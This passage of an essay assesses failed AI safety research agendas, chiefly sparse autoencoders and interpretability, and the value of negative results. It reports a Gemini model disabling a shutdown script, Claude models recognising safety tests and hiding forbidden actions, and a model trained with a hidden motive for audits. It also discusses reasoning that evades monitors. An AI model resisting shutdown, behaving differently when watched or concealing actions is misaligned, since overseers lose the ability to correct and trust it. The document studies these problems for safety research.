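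Bushnaq thought many people missed this because papers often reported the damage relative to the effect of setting the activity to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the SAE, and 12 with the activity set to zero. The SAE has then "recovered" 98% of the loss, although an increase of 0.2 can undo a great deal of training.

Leo Gao, who also works on interpretability, basically agreed with Bushnaq and called such figures misleadingly big. Nanda replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality", though he guessed that SAEs could still be useful. So he knew about the measurement problem while the work was under way. Linear probes already existed, and another group had found in 2023 that they were very good at classification. The team could probably have run a comparison like the one of March 2025 earlier, so the criticism of its measurements is fair and not just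 hindsight.

Proxy tasks may have been less helpful at the beginning than they look now. Smith and colleagues found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much to conclude from one success or failure. Nanda and colleagues praise the exploratory work of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, and Lindsey finds proxy tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research itself. Running one or two hard comparisons before spending months on better reconstruction scores would probably have been enough.

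### What the team kept

DeepMind did not abandon SAEs completely. Nanda and colleagues still consider them a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for. In one project they supervised, researchers studying why language models make things up came across latents that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew facts about. Changing these latents could make the model invent an answer where it would have admitted ignorance, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. Once researchers know what they are looking for, though, Nanda and colleagues recommend building a set of examples and using a simpler method.

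SAEs also remained in use. DeepMind had released its Gemma Scope SAEs for others to study, and the public platform Neuronpedia (2026) was still adding SAEs in June 2026. That same month, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new kind of SAE and described SAEs as a valuable tool.

The comparison also showed that a linear probe could detect harmful intent almost perfectly, which Smith and colleagues had not expected. They would have missed this if they had tested only SAEs. They suggest using such probes as an inexpensive way to monitor leading models for unsafe behaviour.

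People also applied their skills to other safety problems. Nanda and colleagues describe a case in which a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and traced the behaviour to confusion between its instructions to finish its tasks and to allow the shutdown. When the team stated clearly in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This work required practice in testing explanations of strange behaviour, but not SAEs or access to the model's internal activity.

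Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. In safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference in internal activity between two contrasting prompts and used it to weaken this recognition. The rate then rose to about 8%. Despite years of work on SAEs, they did no better than this simple method.

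### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic had also hoped for a complete explanation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of a "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. The company's interpretability team had long tried to break models down into readable components and explain how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that over the previous year the team had shifted substantially from that aim towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

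Some of Lindsey's reasons concern the models rather than the failure of any method. People now monitor AI systems largely by reading their answers and written reasoning, which works less well when a model does more of its reasoning internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

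Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses these translation tools in its monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The best-known of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026. Like an SAE, it compresses a model's activity and rebuilds it, but it uses a written description in place of a list of latents. It works as follows:

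1. A copy of the language model receives the activity x and writes a short text about it.
2. A second copy receives only this text and produces a list of numbers x̂.
3. Training rewards both copies when x̂ is close to x.

This procedure doesn't require the text to be true or even understandable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which ordinary words have unusual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the texts became more informative as training went on. But the closeness of x̂ to x is another reconstruction score, the kind of measure DeepMind regretted relying on, so separate tests matter a great deal.

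Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which caused odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor had to work out the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in only 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders, but in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAE research went too long without this kind of practical comparison.

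Anthropic also used the tool to look for signs that Claude recognised safety tests without saying so. The texts contained such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The difference suggests that the tool was detecting something real, since if the signs were only errors by the tool, they would probably have appeared in ordinary conversations too.

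But the tool sometimes describes details that are not in the conversation. Anyone can check those against the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also has to write hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, so running it on every token of a long conversation would take too much compute.

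### The case for complete understanding

Some researchers think the field is giving up too early. Four days after DeepMind's essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defended the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao argued that full understanding makes it easier to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, so a method that works now may stop working, and people who know why it works are more likely to see the failure coming.

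Gao argues that this research does have good tests. Researchers can replace a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. They can also switch off everything outside the circuit that supposedly performs a task. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, and weaker versions are used for now. Gao takes the zero scores to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure progress.

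Gao's main evidence of progress is work on models with very few connections. The circuit researchers used in 2022 to explain one simple behaviour of a language model had more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they had to train new models designed to be easy to interpret, and even in these, a randomly chosen neuron is usually harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to build larger ones.

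Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such models will become cheap enough to compete with the leading ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls models designed for readability a possible middle way, since they pursue the ambitious goal by changing the engineering, but says it is unclear whether they can ever provide a complete explanation.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that complete understanding is possible, because a capable AI system contains more detail about the world than any person can keep in mind. Answering one question at a time does not avoid the problem, because someone would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the system changes the answer. The commenter added that if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable, their aim is no longer very different from DeepMind's. Méloux and colleagues have a related doubt about whether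 there is a single true explanation to find. They prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people predict and control a model.

Another commenter defended Gao by pointing to a weakness of the practical methods. If developers use a probe to find bad behaviour and then train the model until the probe stops reacting, they may teach the model to hide the behaviour. A deeper understanding of the model might make hidden behaviour easier to detect and might let developers fix the cause. This seems to be the best reason to keep some people working on the ambitious approach, since it would matter most for the most dangerous systems.

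### Starting, growing and changing course

Starting work on SAEs in 2023 was a good bet. Individual neurons seemed unreadable, the method was simple, and a working dictionary of features would have helped with nearly every other problem in interpretability. Even if the work failed, it was likely to leave usable tools, and there was little evidence against SAEs then. In December 2025 the team criticised how it had measured progress but did not say that starting had been a mistake.

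The growth of SAE work is easier to criticise. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. They reasoned that so much work had made most sense while SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked less likely. That supports having fewer people work on SAEs in 2025, but it doesn't show that too many did in 2024. A better reason to think too many did is that much of the 2024 work went into improving a score that nobody knew how to interpret. Another design with a slightly lower error was probably less useful than a good comparison with a linear probe.

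Cammarata now argues that neurons were readable all along. He also complains more broadly that researchers developed ever more sophisticated ways to reconstruct a network's activity and usually ignored the network itself. If he is right, too many people switched from studying neurons to SAEs, though his evidence came only in 2026.

DeepMind responded well once it had run a proper test. It retrained SAEs on chat data to give them a fair chance, published the failure, and said what would make it return to SAEs, such as significant progress on their main flaws. It changed its priorities about a year and a half after Anthropic's 2023 paper. By contrast, many designers of image defences were still repeating a well-known mistake years after their colleagues had explained it.

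The negative results mostly concern the method. They show that current SAEs lose information and miss features, but not that complete reverse-engineering is impossible or useless. Nanda and colleagues accept that they can't rule it out and call it one bet among several. But the practical successes of 2025 and 2026 came from a very incomplete understanding of the models, which weakens the old argument that interpretability has to be complete before it can help with safety. Because DeepMind and Anthropic are both now concentrating on nearer goals, an additional researcher may well be worth more on the ambitious approach than in 2024, even if its chance of success has fallen.

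## What abandoned agendas leave behind

None of the agendas in the five cases has reached its original goal, although people are still working on several of them. Each left something behind, such as a negative result (a finding that a method does not do what people hoped), a tool, or a group of people with new skills. The value of what a failure leaves behind is L in the formula for expected value, and it can determine whether a long shot was worth attempting.

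MIRI has two rows in the table because it published one of its programmes and kept the other private.

| Agenda | Did anyone publish the failure? | Did anyone identify the cause? | Which tools do people still use? | Where did the people go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's published theory | Partly: its leaders explained why they stopped supporting it | No: people disagree on whether the problem or the method was wrong | Logical induction, as a research topic; the vocabulary of inner alignment | Independent research; Anthropic |
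| MIRI's undisclosed research | Yes, but without technical details | No | None that outsiders know of | Some stayed at MIRI; one now leads Redwood |
| Defences for image classifiers | Yes, mostly researchers who broke other people's defences | For many broken defences, but not for the underlying fault | Adversarial training, RobustBench, rules for testing | Many to language models |
| Redwood's injury filter | Yes, with a later correction | Redwood suspected several causes and isolated none | Hardly any, though the data and models are public | Other projects at Redwood |
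| Explaining single neurons | Yes, as low scores in 2023 | Most blamed superposition, which Cammarata now disputes | Language models that write descriptions of neurons | Many to SAEs; some are back at neurons |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, in a forum post and several papers | Partly | SAEs themselves, mainly for discovery | DeepMind's team to nearer-term safety work |

People reported nearly all of these failures in some form but rarely established the cause. The main exception is the work on image classifiers, where researchers showed exactly why particular defences had looked stronger than they were.

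A team that knows why earlier work failed knows what to change. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, give the example of recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. These networks were hard to train because the training signal fades as it travels back through many steps, a problem Bengio and colleagues analysed in 1994. Three years later Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed a network specifically to overcome it. Redwood's list of possible faults gives a successor much less guidance.

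### Tests that a right idea would pass

A failure says little about an idea unless the idea would probably have passed the test if it were right. Let a be the probability that a right idea passes, and b the probability that a wrong one passes anyway. After a failure,

new odds = old odds × (1 − a)/(1 − b).

Suppose someone gives an idea even odds of being right. If a right idea passes a test 80% of the time and a wrong one 10%, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, and the idea's probability falls from 50% to about 18%. If a right idea passes only 30% of the time and a wrong one still passes 10%, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, and the probability falls only to about 44%.

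Six independent failures on the weaker test count as much as one on the stronger test. A single weak failure may therefore seem too minor to write up. But if six teams each get a failure on the weaker test and none reports the failure, nobody can add the six together.

Redwood's project was a weak test, since even a sound idea could easily have failed with such a small classifier. Attacks on image defences are a very strong test, because a single permitted attack that pushes a defence's accuracy below the figure its designers reported is enough to refute their claim. It refutes the claim only for that defence, which is partly why researchers could break so many defences without discouraging people from designing more.

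Marks and DeepMind's team disagreed largely about whether even perfect SAEs might fail the team's test, as Marks thought they might. This objection applies less to the artificial test with known features, because SAEs are meant to find features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of the four designs in that test missed nearly all the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

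Before seeing the result of a test, people should estimate the chance that a good idea would pass. After an idea fails, its supporters are tempted to call the test unfair, and its critics are tempted to say that any decent idea would have passed.

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, proposes sorting failures into flawed methods, sound experiments with a negative outcome, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two happened. Lee considers a flawed method worth reporting only if the mistake is common enough that a warning would help others. Hiding the gradient in image defences is clearly such a mistake. Redwood's result and many other abandoned agendas belong in the third category.

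### When others would repeat the attempt

A negative result is also worth more if others would otherwise have made the same attempt. If writing up a failure takes a month and deters just one other team from spending a year on the same dead end, it saves a net eleven months of work.

Those savings go to other people, so the team that failed has little reason to provide them. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models two firms that can each choose between two lines of research. A firm that reaches a dead end keeps quiet because it gains when its rival wastes time there. In the model, this secrecy leads to wasteful repetition, and firms also abandon the risky project too early. *Rewarding Failure* (Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki) adds that intellectual property law lets firms profit from successful research but gives them no easy way to profit from what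 they learned by failing. MIRI's secrecy had a different motive but creates the same risk of repetition.

Discouraging repetition is only good if the first verdict was right. After the weaker test in the example, the idea still has a 44% chance of being right, and publishing a failure that drives everyone away could do more harm than not publishing it. If Cammarata is right, something like this happened with neurons after the low scores of 2023. A report of a failure is more useful if it estimates how likely a correct idea was to pass the test.

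### How many failures go unpublished

The best-known evidence comes from psychology. In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Haeffel (2022) writes in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* that when nearly all hypotheses are supported, either all the theories are correct or the literature is biased.

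Unpublished failures probably don't account for the whole gap. Lee cites Franco and colleagues, who found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. If 44% of all tests succeeded, and all the successes and a third of the failures were published, about 70% of published results would be positive, well short of 96%. The rest of the gap could come from researchers who keep analysing their data until they get a positive result, or who save registered reports for ideas they are less sure of.

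Other comparisons have found smaller differences. *Preregistration in practice* describes two that included studies whose researchers had registered a plan without a journal accepting it in advance. In one, 64% of the registered studies had positive results, compared with 79% of the others. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. The bias is easier to see where people can count all the trials that took place. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, compared with 48% of those with negative results.

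Researchers who expect reviewers to dislike a null result seem to be right. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024) asked economists to rate studies that differed only in their results. The economists rated studies with null results as less important, less publishable and even less precisely estimated, although the precision was the same. Journal editors were about as biased as PhD students. The penalty was larger when experts had predicted a large effect, which is when a null result should change people's minds the most.

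### Machine learning's record

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every paper that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 reported that machine learning was faster and only 4 reported that it was slower. No comparable count exists for AI safety.

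In 60 of those 76 papers, the comparison was unfair. Some compared a quick, rough answer from the new method with a slow, very accurate one from the old method. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, and the standard method did better in seven.

Researchers found a way to observe how rarely papers report failures. One popular technique is well known to be slower than standard methods, but in a random sample of 60 papers that used it, only 7 mentioned how the speeds compared. By contrast, of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods, 61 said so in the abstract.

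Research on SAEs had similar problems. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted that surprisingly few negative results had appeared on practical tasks, and that the encouraging studies each examined a single example and varied in the rigour of their comparisons. A post about the same research, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, says the researchers wanted SAEs to win and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results". The SAEs' advantage disappeared each time the researchers looked hard for a strong simpler method.

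If an abandoned agenda's failures were missing from the literature, a careful reader in 2024 would have been too optimistic about it through no fault of their own. This complicates any judgement of people who joined early. Researchers who knew of failures and did not report them have less of an excuse.

DeepMind reported its failure in a forum post because Smith and colleagues did not think the results were a good fit for a paper. Informal criticism can have little influence even when it is sound. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, mention a researcher who found that a new training method had looked good only because its competitor was badly tuned. The researcher thought nobody would value a paper on this and left the finding on Twitter. They also point out that a critique of Ilyas and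 colleagues' paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper.

Attempts to create a home for negative results have had mixed success:

- *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, the page for a workshop on language processing, lists 118 papers from 2020 to 2025. The number has stayed between 15 and 26 a year. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2026) scheduled a seventh edition for October.
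- A series for elegant ideas that unexpectedly don't work began with Forde, Ruiz and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, or an event close to it, in 2020. In 2026 it covered language models in April (Blaas, DCosta and colleagues) and turns to biology on 11 December (Koo, Brbic and colleagues).
- NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* reviewed plans before results, much as registered reports do. The index dblp lists only two editions, in 2020 and 2021.
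- An online journal for negative results in machine learning has seen little activity in recent years, according to Karl and colleagues.

These are tiny numbers for a field in which a single conference, NeurIPS, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025.

In 2026 NeurIPS let researchers submit a paper to its main track as a "Negative Results" contribution. Its reviewing guidelines require such a paper to explain the result through deeper analysis, to change how people approach an important question, and to be surprising. The paper does not have to offer a solution.

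Asking reviewers how surprising a result is can be risky because of hindsight bias. Forecasts made before the experiment would be a fairer measure, although the economists' reaction to predicted effects suggests that forecasts might not make reviewers any kinder.

The conference's two examples of good negative results also differ from most abandoned agendas, because the researchers were not reporting that their own method had failed. One example is a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and the other shows that the usual explanations of why neural networks work on new data must be wrong. Karl and colleagues note that papers exposing faults in established methods are already easier to publish than papers about a new method that did not work. The new category may therefore do little for a team like Redwood's.

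A new method may fail because of a bug or poor tuning, so some people think there is good reason that failures are hard to publish. Karl and colleagues reply that a success may also come from lucky tuning or a convenient choice of data. That is true, but a genuine success shows that at least one version of an idea works, whereas the failure of one version leaves all the others open. The risk of bugs and poor tuning is a good reason to demand strong tests, but it does not justify ignoring a failure when the test was strong.

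Lee thinks language models have strengthened the case for reporting failures. Leaving them unreported made sense when finding someone else's failed attempt took longer than trying again, but a model can now search thousands of reports quickly. Lee has not tested whether records of failure improve a model's judgement, and warns that a large number of careless reports could be worse than the current lack of reports.

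### Do by-products justify a failed agenda?

Almost any well-funded group of able people will produce some useful tools and train some newcomers in five years. People often cite such results to defend a failed agenda, but if those results were enough, hardly any agenda with good staff could count as a mistake.

Under the expected-value formula, an agenda with no chance of success has a value of L − C, where C is what the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere, including the by-products of that other work. The defence that by-products alone justify an agenda therefore holds only if L is larger than C. In the earlier example L was 5 and C was 10, so the by-products were worth half of what the other work would have achieved, and the chance of success had to make up the difference.

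Interpretability is a good test case because it trained so many people. Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, while Nanda came to think its most ambitious aim was probably dead. These researchers have skills that safety research needs. But many of them would presumably have learned to do research in another area without interpretability, so the value of this training depends on how many would otherwise not have worked on AI safety, or would have been less useful at it.

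It is also unclear whether the tools were worth the effort. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda's example is again Anthropic's simple steering, which did not need SAEs. If the most useful later work needs little of what an agenda built, the case for that agenda rests mainly on the people it trained. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team now chooses problems partly by its comparative advantage, so its old skills still shape its work, although the team is not an impartial judge of how much those skills are worth.

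The defence can also reflect outcome bias, this time in the agenda's favour. Someone who looks back for useful by-products will usually find a few, and may then credit the original decision for results that were due to luck. A fair estimate of L uses only what people could have expected at the start. They could have known that a public dataset would help others even if the main experiment failed, or that secret research would help hardly anyone, though they could not have predicted a particular discovery.

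A better defence is that some by-products arise only when people attempt the hard problem. Researchers developed the theory of superposition because they were trying to explain whole networks and kept finding neurons they couldn't interpret. Someone who only wanted to detect harmful prompts could have trained a linear probe and never noticed those neurons. Hubinger and colleagues' account of systems that acquire their own goals grew out of MIRI's work on ideal agents rather than an attempt to improve a particular product.

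The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related criticism of judging interpretability by practical tests. These tests compare interpretability with methods that skip the extra work of looking inside the model. The research that survives is then the research that wins the comparison, which may not be the research that taught people the most. This is a drawback of DeepMind's new approach, though SAE research suffered from having too few such comparisons.

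This version of the defence covers fewer by-products than people usually claim. Linear probes existed before SAEs, so an agenda that compared the two produced the comparison but not the probes. The defence also supports keeping some people on a hard problem more than it supports sending hundreds to it, since the insights that depend on ambition seem to come from small groups. And insights count only if other people can see them, which rules out most of whatever MIRI learned about optimisation in its undisclosed programme.

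## What would have happened without the agenda

A by-product counts in an agenda's favour only if the world would otherwise have gone without it. The vocabulary of inner alignment grew out of MIRI's work, but someone else might have coined similar terms a few years later. MIRI's researchers might also have spent those years on something better. People who say that an agenda was or wasn't worth it often fail to separate what the field would lack without the agenda from what the same people and money would have achieved on their next-best project.

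An agenda can look good when we ask whether others would have produced its results, but bad when we ask what else the team could have done, or the reverse. A team may build a dataset that nobody else would have built but pass up a project twice as valuable. Another team may find only what its rivals would have found within months but have had nothing better to do.

Suppose an agenda missed its goal but left by-products worth 5 units, and informed people's estimates of what the next-best project would have been worth range from 2 to 12. The agenda's net value then lies between 5 − 2 = +3 and 5 − 12 = −7, so even someone who knows exactly what the agenda left behind can't tell whether the world is better off for it. If every value between 2 and 12 is equally likely, there is a 30% chance that the agenda did more good than the alternative would have, and its expected net value is −2.

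A critic who discounts an agenda's by-products because other people would have produced them anyway has to discount the next-best project for the same reason. If others would have produced 3 of the agenda's 5 units, the agenda added only 2, and the range becomes 0 to −10. If they would also have done half of the next-best project, that project would have added only 1 to 6 units, and the range becomes +1 to −4.

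These figures describe consequences, not the quality of the decision. A team can choose well and still end up at −7.

### Discoveries that several people made

Nobody can rerun history without a given agenda, but independent discoveries come close to showing what would have happened. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, so it would exist even if one of them had never taken up mathematics. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) dates the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to 1963 and lists reinventions in 1976 and 1988.

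Such cases may make discoveries seem more inevitable than they are. Once somebody publishes a result, others stop looking for it, so when a discovery was made only once, we can't tell whether anyone else would have made it.

Somebody else is also more likely to find a result if many groups are working on the problem. Suppose each other group has an independent 20% chance of finding it within five years. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%, compared with 20% for a single group. Carlini may well be right that somebody else would have written his paper on attacking image classifiers, because so many people worked on them. The same claim would be less convincing for logical uncertainty, which hardly anyone outside MIRI was working on in 2013. A five-year delay also does more harm if people need the result before a deadline, as MIRI's leaders thought they did.

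### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Funding decisions offer a better comparison. Many agencies score applications and fund those above a line, so applicants just above and just below it should differ in little except luck. In 2011 Jacob and Lefgren used this method on applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that a grant led to only about one additional publication over the next five years. They thought this understated the effect of funding, partly because unsuccessful applicants may have found money elsewhere. But finding other money is part of what would have happened without the grant. In Chile, Benavente and colleagues found that grants increased the number of papers but not their quality.

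In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) followed junior scientists who applied for NIH grants between 1990 and 2005, comparing 561 who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly missed. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Before the decision, the two groups were alike on all 11 measures examined, such as earlier publications and institutional reputation.

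The near misses and narrow winners who stayed active published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. In the first five, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. The near misses did this with about $0.29 million less NIH money each.

A near miss also raised a researcher's chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points. To check whether only the best of the near misses had stayed, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners with many papers and few hits until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still did better, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

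The people who left also matter to a funder. Suppose 88 near misses remain for every 100 narrow winners, and each of them writes 20 papers in five years. Even if everyone who left never published again, the near misses would produce about 283 hits and the winners about 266. On these rough figures, the grants made little difference to the total number of hits.

If nobody had funded a given AI safety agenda, the field could have lost a good deal. A biomedical researcher turned down by the NIH can apply again or approach another agency, but a team turned down by one of the few funders of AI safety may have nowhere else to go, as former members of MIRI's Agent Foundations team found in 2024. Refusing such a team may therefore end the work or move the people to an AI company.

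Wang and colleagues could not say how far their result extends beyond near misses. A narrow rejection is also a much smaller setback than spending three years on an idea that doesn't work. When an agency rejects one applicant, it funds another, and these comparisons don't account for what that money produces, which is part of the counterfactual too.

### Fields after the death of a leading scientist

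An agenda can also hold back work that nobody sees because it never starts. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for such work by studying what happened when 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

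After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though that figure is uncertain. The newcomers came mostly from other fields and drew on different literature. The increase in papers by non-collaborators was largest for the most influential work, at about 38% for papers in the top 1% by citations.

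The scientists do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Fewer than 1% of them sat on an NIH review panel. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging someone so prominent was enough to deter outsiders.

If a dominant research agenda also discourages people from pursuing rival agendas, the work given up for it includes those rivals as well as the best project its own team could have done instead. Work on sparse autoencoders may have discouraged people from studying neurons, although they also had reason to stop because neurons scored poorly.

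Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. US medical schools employ more than 200,000 faculty members, so when a leader dies, plenty of people nearby can move in. In a field of a few dozen people, nobody may be available to replace a leader. A death also leaves the subfield's problems and funding in place. If MIRI had never existed, some of its problems might never have been named or funded, leaving newcomers with nothing to take over.

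### Ideas that arrive before their tools

The idea behind an agenda may be right even if the agenda failed and nobody would have done better at the time. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A good idea can likewise fail, and so look like a bad one, because it doesn't suit them.

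Neural networks are the main example. Training them consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which a computer can split into many small calculations and do at once. The processors of the 1980s and 1990s worked through instructions mostly one at a time, and much of their work was moving data to and from memory. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and films, were far better at doing many calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

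Software also mattered, because until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write.

Hooker thinks specialised chips are making it harder to pursue research outside the mainstream. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the chips built for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that hardware built for transformers, the design behind most language models, could hold back other approaches to generative AI, such as text diffusion.

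The hardware lottery may also affect interpretability. In 2020 Hooker noted that existing chips could not take advantage of irregularly removed connections in a network. That is probably one reason the sparse, readable models that Leo Gao favours are so expensive to train. A new kind of chip could make his agenda look much better without any new idea about interpretability.

But the hardware lottery is too easy an excuse, since supporters of any failed idea can say that it was ahead of its time. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Even if an idea is right, a team that spends ten years on it now may achieve less than one that leaves it alone if the idea needs machines that won't exist for thirty years. Whether the team chose badly depends on what it could have known about the obstacle. Researchers had argued in the early 1980s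 that neural networks needed hardware that could do many calculations at once, so at least some of them knew about the obstacle.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

The best-known reversal in AI began with a theorem about the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. One version had 400 light-sensitive inputs connected to 512 "association units", each of which received signals from at most 40 inputs. Each output unit added up weighted signals from the association units and switched on if the total passed a threshold. Training adjusted only the weights on the signals to the output units.

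In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied what such a machine could compute if each association unit took input from only a small part of the picture. They proved that it could not compute parity, which is whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, unless at least one unit took input from the whole picture. They also proved that to determine whether a figure was in one piece, some units would need input from more and more of the picture as the picture grew.

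The smallest case of parity has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and an output that should switch on when exactly one of them is active. A single unit switches on if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and t is the threshold. It has to stay off when neither input is active, so t can't be negative. It has to switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Their sum is then greater than t as well, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are active, which is wrong.

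Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit switches on only when both inputs are active, and it then subtracts 2 from the output's total. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and t = 0.5, the total is 1 for either input alone and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for both, so the output is always correct. Researchers knew by the early 1960s that intermediate layers could do this, but they lacked a good way to train them.

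### What people inferred from it

The theorems did not cover networks with several trainable layers. For those, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Yet many people took their book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers with explicit rules, whose supporters needed to justify its growing share of money and authority.

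*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes a 1970 review by David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, who objected that enthusiasts had never regarded the simple perceptron as more than a first step. Block also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. This was a fair reply for anyone trying to imitate human perception, but it did not provide a way to train larger networks.

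The book also gets too much of the credit, or blame, for what followed. Two of the main American groups, which had both struggled to train networks with several layers, had left neural networks by the mid-1960s, before it was published. Bernard Widrow's group moved to signal processing, and the group at the Stanford Research Institute began building a mobile robot with symbolic methods. Minsky later said that the book had ended a literature of several thousand papers, but the field was already shrinking. Papert also seems to have found the usual story too simple. His essay *One AI or Many?*, available on Daily Papert, retells it as a fairytale about two sister sciences, in which he had been given a part.

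### What changed later

In the 1980s researchers showed that backpropagation could train the intermediate layers, and interest in neural networks revived, but many experts doubted that it would last. Olazaran quotes the vision researcher Tomaso Poggio, who joked in the late 1980s about a virus that infects brain scientists with a new enthusiasm every twenty years. Poggio thought neural networks might well fall out of favor as perceptrons had. In 1988 Minsky and Papert still saw little change in the field's basic ideas.

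Faster chips later made it possible to train much deeper networks, and all the leading AI systems are now neural networks with many layers. The 1969 theorems are still true, but the inference that larger networks would be useless was wrong.

Leaving neural network research in the 1960s was not necessarily foolish. Researchers had no good training method and no suitable computers, and several who left went on to do useful work. The mistake is easier to see in the field as a whole, which left very few people working on a problem that Minsky and Papert themselves had called open. Poggio's joke shows that a leading researcher could doubt neural networks even after backpropagation had revived them, so it would be unfair to expect people in 1970 to have foreseen their success.

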